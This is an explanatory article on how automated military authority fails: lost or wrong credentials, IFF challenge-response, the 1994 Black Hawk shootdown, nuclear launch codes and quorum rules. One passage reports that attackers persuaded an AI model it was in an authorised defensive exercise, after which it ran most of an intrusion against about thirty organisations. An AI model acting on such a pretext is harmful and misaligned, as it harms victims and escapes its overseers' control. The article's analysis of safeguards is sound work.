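# Failure modes of automated authority over armed forces: lost credentials, misclassified personnel, and software or hardware faults

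## How an automated force decides whom to obey and whom to treat as an enemy

Armed forces have given machines some power over the use of force for decades. Air-defence systems such as the US Army's Patriot missile batteries and the US Navy's Aegis ships can automatically sort aircraft into friends and enemies, electronic locks control access to some weapons, and newer software recommends targets. Automated authority is a machine's power to start, carry out or block a use of force or a security action without a person deciding each one. A machine with this power depends on codes, lists and sensors for information about people, aircraft and places. If that information is wrong, the machine can attack a friend, obey an impostor or refuse its rightful commander. This can happen even when every part works as intended.

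### Two kinds of record

An automated force needs one record of who may command it, and another of whom it must protect and whom it may attack.

The command record is an access list that sets out who may give which orders or enter which places. Each person or program on the list holds a credential that proves identity, such as a code, a card or a cryptographic key. Under *JP 3-01*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for defence against aircraft and missiles, the commander of a joint force delegates powers to an area air defence commander, who can pass them down to regional and sector commanders. These delegations can be limited by time, scope or type of operation, so a correct list can become outdated.

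In air defence, the target record consists of tracks, which are radar contacts that crews follow on screen. Crews use a decision tree to classify each track as, for example, friendly, hostile, unknown or neutral, and follow it until it leaves the area. On the ground, the equivalents are lists of targets, lists of protected sites and registers of personnel.

The two kinds of record overlap in identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system that sends an aircraft a coded question and treats a correct coded reply as proof that the aircraft is friendly. The secret key aboard the aircraft is a credential, and the reply it produces changes the aircraft's entry in the target record. A fault in the key can therefore cause the system to misclassify a friendly aircraft as an enemy.

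Authentication means checking that someone is who they claim to be, and authorisation means deciding what that person may order. A sergeant with a genuine identity card may still have no right to order a missile launch. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide authorisation further. Identification authority allows a commander to label a track. Commit authority allows preparation, such as sending a fighter to intercept or telling a battery to track and target. Only engagement authority allows a decision to fire, and that decision remains separate even when one unit holds all these powers. Senior commanders can keep engagement authority for themselves so that a junior unit does not widen a conflict by accident.

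### The life of a credential

The most detailed public rules on credentials are the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They cover online services and do not address weapons, but a military code or card goes through the same stages as an online credential.

When an organisation issues a credential, it establishes who the holder is, links the credential to that person's record and notes the date and time. The holder later presents the credential by showing a card, typing a code or carrying a device that answers a radio query. The machine then checks whether the credential is genuine and still valid. A credential stops working after its expiry date. NIST advises holders to obtain a replacement before then, and advises services to tell users if they were refused because their credential had expired. A weapon also needs to distinguish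 expired credentials from forged ones, because otherwise a friendly pilot's expired code and an enemy's forged code both appear as a failed check.

Revocation cancels a credential before it expires. NIST tells organisations to assume that a lost credential has been stolen, to treat a damaged one as compromised too, and to cancel both promptly. It reasons that a compromised credential left in force usually does more harm than a good one cancelled by mistake. This is much less certain for a force in combat than for a website, where a wrongly excluded user can wait. Leaving a stolen credential active risks a takeover, in which someone without the right to command gives the orders, while cancelling a good one risks a lockout, in which the rightful commander cannot give any. A wrongly cancelled identification friend or foe (IFF) key could also expose a friendly aircraft to its own side's missiles.

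Replacing a lost credential is awkward for the same reason. NIST allows recovery through saved codes, codes sent to a known address, trusted contacts or a fresh identity check. A code sent by text message is valid for at most ten minutes, and one posted within the contiguous United States for at most 21 days. In *Protocols*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, Ross Anderson describes having to show his passport and the car's log book, pay over £200 and wait a week to replace a lost key for his 2012 Mercedes. For some other cars, any local garage would sell a spare for very little. The slow procedure keeps thieves out, but a commander under attack does not have a week, and an impostor could also use any faster procedure.

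### How a coded question and reply works

The simplest electronic credential is a fixed code, which anyone who records it can reuse. Early remote controls for cars broadcast the same serial number each time. Anderson recounts that from about 1995, thieves used a device called a grabber to record the signal and play it back after the owner had left. Manufacturers lengthened the code from 16 to 32 bits, but thieves could still record and replay it.

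Challenge and response solves this problem by changing the question every time. In a car's engine lock it works as follows:

1. The manufacturer stores the same secret key, K, in the engine controller, E, and in a chip in the car key, T.
2. When the driver inserts the car key, the controller sends it a new random number, N. This is the challenge.
3. The chip encrypts its own name together with N, using K, and sends back the result.
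4. The controller uses its copy of K to check that the reply contains the right name and the right number. It accepts only a correct reply that arrives within the time limit.

In the notation that *Protocols* uses, where braces mark whatever the key encrypts, the exchange is:

E → T : N
T → E : T, {T, N}_K

A recorded reply fails because it contains an old number. The key never travels by radio, so a listener cannot copy it from the signal. But a correct reply shows only that a device holding the key answered, not who has the device or where it is. Thieves exploited this in cars with keyless entry by placing one relay by the owner's front door and another beside the car to carry signals between the car and the key inside the house. Anderson links such devices to a 56 per cent rise in vehicle thefts in the UK in 2017. A strict time limit on replies makes relaying harder because the detour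 takes time.

Military IFF applies the same principle to aircraft. *Who Goes There* (1993), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes the American Mark XII system. An interrogator mounted with a radar sends a query along the radar beam. In the encrypted version, Mode 4, the query consists of four timing pulses followed by up to 32 that show it comes from a friendly source. The aircraft's transponder ignores invalid queries, because an enemy who could trigger a reply could also locate the aircraft. It answers a valid query with three pulses after one of sixteen possible delays, and the interrogator matches the reply to the direction of the beam. NATO states have been replacing Mode 4 with a newer encrypted mode, Mode 5, since about 2016.

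Every key in such a system has to be current. In the early 1990s, crews still worked from printed keys and set the values in the transponder by hand. A planned successor, the Mark XV, was to change codes automatically, perhaps every second, so that any recording would go out of date almost at once. It would have required synchronised clocks on thousands of ships and aircraft. Changing codes protects against replay, but a friendly aircraft with an old key or a wrong clock sends a reply that the interrogator rejects. The Pentagon cancelled the Mark XV in 1990 as its cost and complexity grew.

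### What a missing reply shows

A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but friendly and neutral aircraft may also fail to give one. The transponder may be broken or set to the wrong code. The aircraft may belong to an ally with different equipment, or be an airliner with no military key. An enemy may be jamming the signal, or the pilot may have switched the transponder off. Experienced pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that they had done this over Vietnam when entering enemy airspace, because they feared that a query would reveal their position.

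How much suspicion silence deserves depends on the base rate, meaning how common hostile aircraft are among all those in the area. Suppose that a share *f* of the aircraft are friendly, that a share *m* of the friendly ones fail to give a valid reply, and that no enemy ever gives one. The share of silent aircraft that are friendly is then

*fm* / (*fm* + 1 − *f*).

As an invented example, suppose 190 of 200 aircraft are friendly and one friendly aircraft in ten fails to reply. Then 19 friendly aircraft and all 10 enemy aircraft are silent, so about two-thirds of the silent aircraft are friendly. With the same equipment but 100 friendly and 100 enemy aircraft, the friendly share of the silent aircraft falls to about 9 per cent. *Who Goes There* makes the same argument in words, saying that where the United States dominates the air, an unidentified aircraft is probably friendly and failure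 to answer will probably not justify firing.

"Unknown" and "hostile" have to be separate categories both on the screen and in the firing rules. Air-defence units work under a standing instruction that sets when they may fire. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at tracks identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything not identified as friendly, which puts every unknown aircraft in the same danger as a hostile one. The strictest setting, "weapons hold", allows them to fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.

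American doctrine also lets crews treat an unknown aircraft as hostile because of how it behaves. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's rules, crews may assume that an aircraft is friendly while it keeps to the agreed routes, heights and times. One that breaks the rules, and that nobody has positively identified by other means, "may be assumed hostile". The Joint Chiefs acknowledge the danger and leave the choice to the commander, who may accept weaker identification during a mass attack so that no bomber or missile gets through. This is a serious argument when many of the aircraft are hostile and a single miss could destroy a city, but it is much weaker when most of the aircraft are friendly.

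### Types of failure and default responses

The cases in the following sections involve three types of failure. A credential can be lost, stolen, expired or wrong. A record can be false or out of date even when every credential is valid. Equipment, including software, can break down or give false readings. Each type of failure can lead a system to act when it should not or fail to act when it should.

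| Type of failure | Acts when it should not | Fails to act when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | Obeys an impostor, or fires on a friend whose code is wrong | Refuses its rightful commander |
| Record | Attacks a friend or civilian listed as an enemy | Spares an enemy listed as a friend |
| Equipment | Fires at a false track, or without an order | Misses a real attack, or cannot fire |

Measures that reduce one kind of error, whether firing on friends or failing to fire on enemies, often increase the other. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot batteries were under a permanent weapons hold against aircraft. According to *Who Goes There*, no ground-based missile hit a friendly aircraft, despite many violations of the Army's defended zones, and Patriot contributed essentially nothing to defence against enemy aircraft. That lost contribution mattered little to a coalition that controlled the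 air, but it would have mattered much more against a strong enemy air force.

Designers must also choose what a system does when it cannot establish who is in command or what it is looking at. There are five basic choices:

- Stop, and withhold force until a valid order arrives. This is the usual fail-safe design, though an air-defence battery that stops leaves whatever is behind it undefended.
- Hold position. A drone can circle while its operators restore contact, at the cost of fuel and exposure to attack.
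- Continue the last order. Jamming then cannot halt the mission, and neither can a commander who has changed the plan.
- Hand authority to someone else, such as a deputy or another headquarters. The successor needs a working credential, and a usurper gains a reason to cut off the real commander, a danger related to the subject of a report on AI-enabled coups by the research organisation Forethought. A quorum rule, under which an order counts only if a set number of authorised people approve it, makes one stolen credential insufficient but makes a lockout more likely.
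- Attack. A fail-deadly system uses force, or hands over the power to use it, when it loses contact with commanders. The purpose is to deter an enemy from striking the command first, and a broken radio link can look the same as such a strike.

Burak Oktenli, in a 2026 commentary for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that inaction should be the default. His proposed system would wait a limited time for authorisation before a high-stakes action and abort if none arrived. It could take low-risk, reversible steps, such as gathering more sensor data, without approval. The proposal suits a strike that can wait, but is harder to apply to an incoming missile, where seconds of delay can decide the outcome. An enemy able to block the authorisation could also prevent the system from firing.

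### How much authority military AI has in 2026

The most widespread use of AI close to the decision to kill is recommending targets. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes software that combines intercepted messages, satellite images and other intelligence into ranked lists of targets. US forces have used such tools in operations, most recently in Iran, including commercial AI models reportedly built into the Maven Smart System. The memo also describes expanding use in Gaza and Ukraine. A person still formally approves each strike, but the software has already selected and ranked the options, and outdated or corrupt data can pass through it into the decision. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes the operator's role as shifting from decision-maker to supervisor while faster operations leave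 less time for thought. The essay offers reasoning but no measurements, so it doesn't show how large this effect is in real military units.

Air defence forces have automated identification more fully, and for longer, than other forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe automatic identification on Aegis ships and Patriot batteries as having "no man in the loop", meaning that the system labels tracks without human involvement. Permission to fire is a separate matter. They say automatic identification can reduce the crew's workload and speed up identification when the sky is crowded, but warn that it can also lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians or accidental protection for the enemy.

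Some attack drones can complete the last part of a strike by themselves, including some loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving onto a target. An operator cannot call back a drone that finishes its strike without a radio link. Oktenli would require a person's positive approval before such a weapon attacked near protected civilian infrastructure.

AI agents, programs that carry out a chain of steps towards a goal, are at an earlier stage in military use, and the clearest evidence of what they can do comes from hacking. Oktenli describes an intrusion, disclosed in November 2025, in which a state-linked group used an AI model against roughly thirty organisations. The model carried out most of the operation, and people intervened at only a handful of points. The attackers had persuaded it that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. Oktenli concludes that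 a mechanism outside the model, preferably anchored in hardware, should check permission before each action. Persuading the model would then not be enough to get an action approved, although the mechanism would still depend on its own access list and keys, which can also be wrong.

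## Two American helicopters shot down over Iraq in 1994 after using the wrong identification code

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The passengers included American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser. The helicopters belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, a coalition effort to protect Iraq's Kurds after the 1991 Gulf War. Coalition fighters kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel, while an AWACS (Airborne Warning and Control System) radar aircraft flew over Turkey to track and direct coalition flights.

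An Air Force accident board took testimony from 137 witnesses in six weeks. Its president concluded that the helicopters had been using the wrong IFF code, and that this had prevented the fighters from receiving a reply in one of the system's modes. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the investigation in *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) and found that the wrong code did not explain why the fighters' equipment showed no friendly reply.

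### The code and the flight list

An F-15 could query other aircraft in four modes. Mode 1 was a general identification signal with only 32 possible codes, and the operation used two of them. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, gives the codes as 42 for flights over Turkey and 52 for flights inside the no-fly zone. The Black Hawks kept sending 42 after they crossed into the zone.

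The helicopter pilots did not know the zone had its own code. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely used the outside code inside the zone and that nobody had told them this was a mistake. The AWACS crew could see which code the helicopters were sending but did not correct it.

The coalition ran its Army helicopters and Air Force jets through separate headquarters. After the mission changed in September 1991, it abolished the post responsible for communication between the two and did not replace it. By April 1994, nobody from the helicopter detachment had attended the air staff's weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months.

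The same gap affected the daily order in which the air staff listed the times and IFF codes of all coalition flights. For the Black Hawks, the order gave the codes but put "as required" in place of flying times, because the helicopters' schedules changed with daily needs. The Army's weekly schedules lacked the detail that planners needed, and its daily updates arrived too late for the next day's order. The head of an F-16 squadron had obtained the helicopter schedule on his own initiative, because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. The F-15 squadron flew no such missions, and its leader had not obtained the schedule.

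The F-15 pilots also had reason to expect no other coalition aircraft in the zone, because written orders said that none should enter until fighters had searched it. The Black Hawks had an official exception because they flew so often to the Army's forward headquarters in Zakhu, a town just inside the zone, but nobody had told the fighter pilots.

### From first radar contact to missile launch

The F-15s entered the zone at about 10:20, roughly an hour after the helicopters. The Black Hawks had stopped at Zakhu and were now flying towards Irbil, much deeper inside Iraq. At about 10:22, the lead F-15 pilot detected a low, slow aircraft about 40 miles away and reported it. An AWACS controller replied that he had no radar contact there. Mountains had hidden the helicopters from the AWACS, and its crew had just removed the friendly-helicopter symbol from their screens because they assumed the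 helicopters had landed.

The lead pilot queried the contact in Mode 1, saw no valid reply, and then tried Mode 4, the encrypted mode. On the day of the attack he said the first Mode 4 check had been positive. Nine days later he told the board that the friendly reply had lasted only a second, and he attributed it to an anomaly in his equipment. According to Leveson and colleagues, the display showed no friendly reply for the remaining four or five seconds of the query.

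Meanwhile, the AWACS was receiving the helicopters' friendly replies. The board found that these began about seven minutes before the attack, became more frequent over the next three minutes and continued without a break for two. In the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close on the screens for the crew to tell them apart. At about 10:25 the lead pilot reported the contact again from some 20 miles away. This time a controller confirmed a radar return at that spot but did not say that it might be friendly. The *Los Angeles Times* (1994) reported in *‘Multiple Errors’ Cited in Iraq Copter Tragedy* that investigators found that some controllers knew the helicopters were American and failed to tell the colleagues overseeing the F-15s.

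The pilots then flew past the helicopters to look at them. The lead pilot told GAO that he had them in view for three to four seconds, and his wingman estimated two to three seconds for himself. The lead pilot was flying at about 450 knots, about 500 feet above the helicopters and 1,000 feet to one side. The board thought it unlikely that either pilot could have made out the American markings. The Black Hawks also carried extra fuel tanks on small wings, which made them look like the Hind, a Russian-built helicopter that Iraq flew with weapons mounted in the same place. None of the Black Hawk pictures used to train the F-15 pilots showed these tanks, and the Army had taken its photographs from the ground.

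At 10:28 the lead pilot identified the helicopters as Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "tally two". The lead pilot took this as agreement, but the wingman later said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters. At about 10:30, about eight minutes after the first radar contact, the lead pilot fired a missile at the rear helicopter, and his wingman then shot down the other.

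The fighter pilots had no need to hurry. The helicopters were flying away from the area that the coalition was protecting and had done nothing hostile. The operation's mission director told GAO that the fighters could have returned to Turkish airspace, refuelled and still caught the helicopters before they left the zone. The lead pilot acknowledged that even if the helicopters had been Hinds, they might have been Syrian or Iranian rather than Iraqi.

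### A valid code in the wrong place

The Black Hawks were authorized to be where they were, but they were using code 42, a genuine coalition code, outside the area for which it was valid. The AWACS treated their replies as friendly, while a fighter checking only for code 52 would have rejected them at the same moment.

The wrong code cannot account for all the failed queries. An Air Force task force later found that, on at least two attempts, the settings the F-15 pilots said they had used should have displayed any Mode 1 or Mode 2 reply, whatever its code. (Leveson and colleagues describe this finding as applying to Mode 4, but GAO's account concerns Modes 1 and 2.) The helicopters were sending the correct Mode 2 codes, which are specific to each aircraft. Written orders named Modes 2 and 4 as the main means of identification in the zone, but in his briefing before take-off the lead pilot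 had replaced Mode 2 with Mode 1, in which the helicopters had the wrong code.

Nobody has explained the Mode 4 failure. Tests found no fault in the lead F-15's equipment. The wingman's set could send Mode 4 queries but did not display the replies from a test device. The crashes destroyed one helicopter's transponder and damaged the other's so badly that technicians could tell only that it had been switched on. The board president suggested that the crews might have loaded the wrong Mode 4 codes. The commander of the US Army in Europe objected that nothing in the report supported this.

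Designers can deal with the Mode 1 problem fairly easily by having the system recognise genuine codes issued for another area, show "friendly code, wrong zone" and prompt a call to the aircraft. An enemy could copy a code as simple as Mode 1, so such a reply should not rule out an attack permanently, but it is a strong reason to delay one. The brief Mode 4 reply deserved even more weight, because an enemy without the secret key would find it very hard to produce. A sensible firing rule would block an attack after one valid encrypted reply until someone had explained why the replies stopped.

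### Checks that relied on one another

The coalition appeared to have at least four safeguards against attacking its own helicopters: the flight list, the electronic query, the AWACS crew and the pilots' visual check. Several of these depended on the same information or on one another. After the attack, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that "a series of safeguards" had failed.

The air staff could leave flying times off the list because AWACS crews were supposed to learn the helicopters' movements by radio and pass them on to other aircraft. The F-15 pilots' daily order mentioned the Black Hawks without saying when they would fly, and the AWACS crew did not warn the pilots that the helicopters were already in the zone. The pilots therefore began the visual check expecting an enemy. That expectation amounts to setting *f*, the friendly share, to zero in the previous section's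 formula for silent aircraft. The result is then zero however often friendly transponders fail, so silence looks like proof of an enemy. The operation's record suggested that a friendly aircraft was more likely, since coalition helicopters had made about 1,400 flights in three years and coalition fighters had shot down one aircraft in the zone.

The pilots also relied on each other. The lead pilot treated the wingman's call of "tally two" as a second identification. The officer who examined the charges against the wingman concluded that the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before the wingman answered, thereby relieving him of the duty to make his own identification.

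An officer aboard the AWACS, known as the Airborne Command Element, had the authority to stop the attack. Standing orders required pilots to report any interception of an unidentified aircraft to him, but the F-15 pilots did not. He heard the call about the Hinds anyway and began to wonder whether the Iraqis were setting a trap. He testified that he did not step in because he thought the pilots had not yet committed to an attack. He was waiting for them to ask for guidance, and they continued because they heard no objection.

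Suppose, as an invented example, that four checks each miss a friendly aircraft one time in ten. If the checks are independent, all four will miss it once in 10,000 flights. But if a single fault, such as a missing flight time in the daily order, defeats all four on one flight in 100, the combined system will fail roughly a hundred times as often as its designers expect.

The officer who investigated the AWACS crew recommended against charging them with negligent homicide, on the grounds that the pilots' misidentification of the helicopters was "an independent, unforeseeable, intervening act". That may be a fair test of criminal guilt, but it describes the system poorly, because the pilots' mistake depended partly on what the AWACS crew had not told them.

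In 1994, two pilots decided that the helicopters were Iraqi and chose to fire. The F-15's equipment only sent queries and displayed the results, and the AWACS computers only displayed tracks. The case therefore provides evidence about the information an AI system would receive in such a situation, but not about how well the system would judge it. A program with the same flight list and the same replies would also have had no record of when or where the friendly helicopters were flying. It would have held fire if its rules required positive proof that an aircraft was hostile. If the rules allowed it to attack any aircraft in a closed zone that did not reply, it could have fired within seconds of the first query, before anyone had time to object.

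### Practical drift and missing controls

Scott Snook, a US Army lieutenant colonel who had been a victim of friendly fire, studied the case in his book *Friendly Fire*. He analyses the behaviour of the individuals, the groups and the organisation separately, then connects them through "practical drift", his term for daily practice slowly moving away from written procedure. Each local change makes sense to the people who make it. The drift becomes dangerous when an unusual event forces groups with different habits to depend on one another.

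AWACS crews were supposed to pass each aircraft from the controller for flights over Turkey to the controller for the no-fly zone. Helicopters usually stayed near the border for a short time, so crews stopped handing them over, probably to save work. This caused no trouble while the helicopters stayed near the border. On 14 April they flew deep into the zone, but the controller responsible for them thought they were still near its edge. They had told him they were going to "Lima", and he did not look up which town the code word meant.

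Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues begin with the hierarchy of control, from the Joint Chiefs of Staff down to the aircraft. For each level, they identify a safety constraint, a condition that people at that level must maintain. At the lowest level, nobody may fire at friendly aircraft. The pilots must know who is in the zone, and senior commanders must make sure that the pilots get accurate flight information. They then examine why each level failed to maintain its constraint. Possible reasons include bad instructions, missing feedback, delays, confusion between people with overlapping duties, and a false picture of the situation.

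This method is particularly good at explaining mistakes made by people far from the cockpit. The task force commander believed that all fighter pilots received the helicopter schedule. He flew F-16s and had seen the schedule at their briefings, but didn't realise that the F-16 squadron had made its own arrangements to get it. He also flew as a passenger on the Black Hawks and came away thinking that the AWACS was tracking them properly. No routine check corrected these mistaken impressions.

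The Black Hawks also could not hear the F-15s, because they stayed on the radio frequency for flights over Turkey. The commander testified that his staff had presented this to him as a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. F-15 pilots had orders to switch off the anti-jamming mode when talking to certain aircraft, but nobody had put Black Hawks on the list, so changing frequency alone would not have let the two flights talk.

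Snook attributes the missing handover partly to a broken computer terminal, which prevented two controllers from sitting side by side. Leveson and colleagues reply that crews normally skipped the handover even when the two controllers sat together.

Both accounts differ from that of the Air Force's special task force, which concluded in September 1994 that the incident did not indicate a larger problem in the service. It named two failures by individual crews: the AWACS crew had not given the pilots an accurate picture, and the pilots had misidentified their target. The accident board's president had described a wider chain of events that began with unclear guidance from the operation's headquarters, although the Los Angeles Times reported on 14 July 1994 that the investigators put most of the blame on the AWACS crew.

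The strongest evidence for individual blame comes from GAO. About a week before the attack, F-15 pilots at first ignored an Airborne Command Element's order to break off an interception. The director of operations then told the F-15 representative that this officer had the final say. GAO could not establish whether the wingman, who commanded the squadron, was present, but officials said fighter pilots knew about the episode. The task force commander also thought the pilots who shot down the helicopters had rushed because F-16s, whose pilots were their rivals, were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later. Slow drift does not easily explain why pilots would disregard a rule their superiors had just repeated. Leveson and colleagues reasonably count the weak discipline as a failure of control, but the pilots are still responsible for looking so briefly and not asking.

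Training also made the rules less effective. The accident report found that briefings had simplified the rules for using force, and some pilots did not know all the steps required before an attack. In *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*, Eflein quotes Air Force Secretary Sheila Widnall's 1993 statement that for UN peacekeeping flights "pre-mission briefings are sufficient".

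### Discipline and corrective steps

Military commands investigated 14 officers, and none was convicted of a crime. A court-martial acquitted the AWACS senior director, Captain Jim Wang, of dereliction of duty. The Air Force dropped charges of dereliction and negligent homicide against the F-15 wingman. Both pilots received letters of reprimand, and most of the other officers received letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling.

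In August 1995 the Air Force chief of staff, General Ronald Fogleman, found that several officers' performance reports did not reflect these failures. He barred the two pilots from flying duties for three years and three AWACS officers from controlling aircraft for at least three years. He complained publicly that officers could receive a reprimand and an excellent performance report for the same period.

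Corrective steps began within a day. Commanders added Black Hawk flight times to the daily order, tightened the rules for attacking Iraqi helicopters and defined the AWACS crew's duties more clearly. They also had white stripes painted on the Black Hawks' rotor blades and fitted the helicopters with radios that could reach the fighters. The stripes and radios were especially valuable because they still worked if the flight times in the order were wrong. The Air Force retested every AWACS crew and increased the number of crews from 28 to 40 by August 1996. A second review of the operation, in October 1995, produced 166 more recommendations.

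Commanders also required spoken confirmation that each aircraft had passed a Mode 4 check before it entered the zone. The check would catch a wrongly loaded key while the aircraft was still over friendly territory, but it could not guarantee that the aircraft's equipment would reply an hour later in a mountain valley. Encrypted identification performed poorly again in 2003, when Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft.

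## Nuclear launch codes: lost cards, locked weapons and loss of contact with commanders

Nuclear command systems probably have the longest-tested safeguards against lost and stolen credentials. Since the early 1960s the United States has tried to ensure that its nuclear weapons always work when the rightful commander orders their use, and never work otherwise. Specialists call the tension between these goals the always/never conflict. A lock that stops a rogue officer can also stop a legitimate order.

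The former UN ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick chaired a review of the problem for President George H. W. Bush. Her committee wrote that national guidance required a balance between these "sometimes competing objectives". The arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis describes one of its main recommendations in *Biscuits, Cookies, and Nuclear Bombs* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). On submarines that carry Trident nuclear missiles, the captain had access to the combination of a safe, so the crew could have fired even after losing contact with headquarters. The committee wanted Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, to hold the combination instead. This would stop a rogue captain from firing, but it would also stop a loyal one if an enemy had destroyed his headquarters. Lewis judges that even with this change, the American system leaned towards ensuring that an authorised launch would succeed.

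### How a president proves who he is

Only the US president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule him. In the Congressional Research Service's account, the president would respond to a warning of attack by joining an emergency call with the secretary of defence, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other commanders. An aide who stays near him carries a briefcase, nicknamed the football, which reportedly contains war plans. If the president chose to use nuclear weapons, he would identify himself to officers at the Pentagon with codes unique to him, which he reportedly carries on a card nicknamed the biscuit. According to *Trump and the Nuclear Codes*, the card holds a list of codes and he must give the right one. The Pentagon's command centre would then send encrypted launch orders to the crews.

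Missiles from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in about 15. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide how to respond.

The card shows officers at the Pentagon that the order comes from the president. It does not unlock or launch anything. The locks on the weapons use other codes, which the president does not hold.

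The crews check the order with a further set of codes. Lewis quotes the journalist Douglas Waller, who describes the process for a Trident submarine. A machine at the National Security Agency stamps the same random letters and numbers on two plastic cards and seals each in foil, so that nobody sees them. One card goes to the submarine and the other to Strategic Command. To send a launch order, Strategic Command breaks open its card and includes the code in the message. The submarine's crew then open their own card, and two people compare the codes by eye. Lewis argues that a computer holding the code would be vulnerable to hacking. If the president's card carried this same code, any captain who opened his sealed card could impersonate the president.

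### The card that went missing

General Hugh Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff under President Bill Clinton, described the best-known loss of the card in his memoir. According to Shelton, in *Did President Clinton or One of His Aides Lose the Nuclear Codes?*, a Defense Department official checked the codes at the White House every 30 days and replaced them every four months. Around the year 2000, a presidential aide told the visiting official that Clinton had the codes with him but was in a meeting. The official agreed to check them the next month, when a different official came and accepted the same excuse. The codes had been missing for months by the time they were due for replacement and the aide admitted that he did not know where they were.

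Shelton says his staff issued new codes within minutes. They also changed the checking rule, so the official now has to wait until he can see the codes himself.

Robert Patterson, an Air Force officer who had carried the football for Clinton, told a different story in a 2003 memoir. According to the law professor Jonathan Turley (2010), Patterson wrote that he asked for the card on the morning after the Monica Lewinsky scandal broke in January 1998, to replace it with a new one, and Clinton could not produce it. Shelton blames the aide and Patterson blames the president, but Shelton accepts that they may be describing the same event. Lewis doubts parts of Patterson's account. Patterson places himself in the Oval Office at 7 a.m. that day, but Clinton's published schedule, which officials heavily redacted, shows no meeting before 9 a.m.

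Other stories say that President Jimmy Carter sent his card to the cleaners in a suit, and that President Ronald Reagan's card went missing in hospital after a gunman shot him in 1981. Lewis notes that much of what the public knows about the cards comes from sensational memoirs. The claim that a Clinton-era card disappeared is plausible because two senior insiders support it, but their accounts conflict on who lost it and when.

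Shelton writes that the United States could not have launched a nuclear strike without the codes. Lewis disagrees, arguing that a group of senior officials could still have sent a launch order, although they would have exceeded their authority. Officers further down would probably have objected to an order they could not trace to the president. A missing card would therefore have caused delay and doubt, which could still be disastrous when there are less than ten minutes to decide. The replacement codes took only minutes to issue, but that was in peacetime, after someone had noticed the loss.

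The monthly check should have revealed a lost card within about 30 days. Once officials began to accept the aide's word, a loss could go unnoticed for up to four months, until the cards were next replaced. The NIST guidelines tell organisations to cancel a lost credential promptly, but officials had no reason to cancel a card they believed the president still had. An automated system would have the same flaw if it accepted a "credential present" message without requiring the credential to answer a fresh challenge.

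### Locks on the weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock, built into a nuclear weapon or its launcher, that prevents anyone from arming the weapon without the right code. President John F. Kennedy ordered these locks in June 1962 for American weapons stationed with NATO allies in Europe. Some were on allied aircraft with few American guards, and officials feared that an ally or a thief might seize one.

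Later versions limit the number of attempts. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so someone who can keep guessing will eventually find it. If the lock allows ten attempts (an invented figure), the chance of guessing correctly falls to one in 100,000. After too many wrong codes, the lock disables the weapon until specialists repair or reset it. A saboteur who can reach the keypad can therefore disable the weapon by entering wrong codes.

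Some armed forces considered such locks more dangerous than the people they were meant to stop. Britain relied on the discipline of its officers instead. In 2007 the BBC's *Newsnight* reported that the Royal Air Force had armed its nuclear bombs with a key like a bicycle lock's, without a code, until it retired the last of them in 1998.

In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), Bruce Blair, a Minuteman missile launch officer in the early 1970s, claimed that the US Air Force's Strategic Air Command had defeated the locks on its missiles by setting the unlocking codes to eight zeros. According to Blair, the launch checklist required crews to make sure that the dials showed only zeros. He said that commanders feared the locks would delay a wartime launch, and that real codes came into use only in 1977. Robert McNamara, who had pressed for the locks as defence secretary, told Blair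 that he had known nothing about the zeros.

The Air Force denied the claim in 2014, telling Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. Blair's account deserves weight because he had worked with the equipment, but it is one man's recollection of a classified procedure, and no public document has settled the matter. If he was right, several presidents and defence secretaries relied on a lock that was open, and an audit that checked only whether the missiles had locks would have missed the problem.

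The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls, and it does not depend on secret numbers. In an underground Minuteman launch centre, two officers check each order, and both must turn switches that are too far apart for one person to operate. A launch normally also requires a second centre to send the same command. This protects against one disloyal or unstable officer, but much less against a forged order, because both officers read the same message and compare it with the same sealed code.

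No such rule applies to the president. Another official may confirm that an order really came from him, but cannot veto it. At the lower levels, the system depends on people who might question an order that looked wrong, even if its codes were correct. The Kirkpatrick committee called "loyal and capable personnel" the most important layer of protection. A machine that fired whenever it received a valid code would remove that layer.

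### How many people should have to agree

The two-person rule is a simple quorum rule. An invented example can show the effect of different quorums. In it, each credential holder is unavailable 5 per cent of the time and compromised (an enemy controls their credential) 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

With one holder, the chance of a lockout is 5 per cent and the chance of a takeover is 1 per cent. If two holders must both approve an order, an enemy needs both credentials, so the chance of a takeover falls to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent. But the absence of either holder now blocks an order, so the chance of a lockout rises to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 per cent.

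Spare holders solve much of this problem. If any three of five can approve an order, a lockout requires at least three to be unavailable. There are ten ways to choose three people from five, so the chance that exactly three are unavailable is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² ≈ 0.00113.

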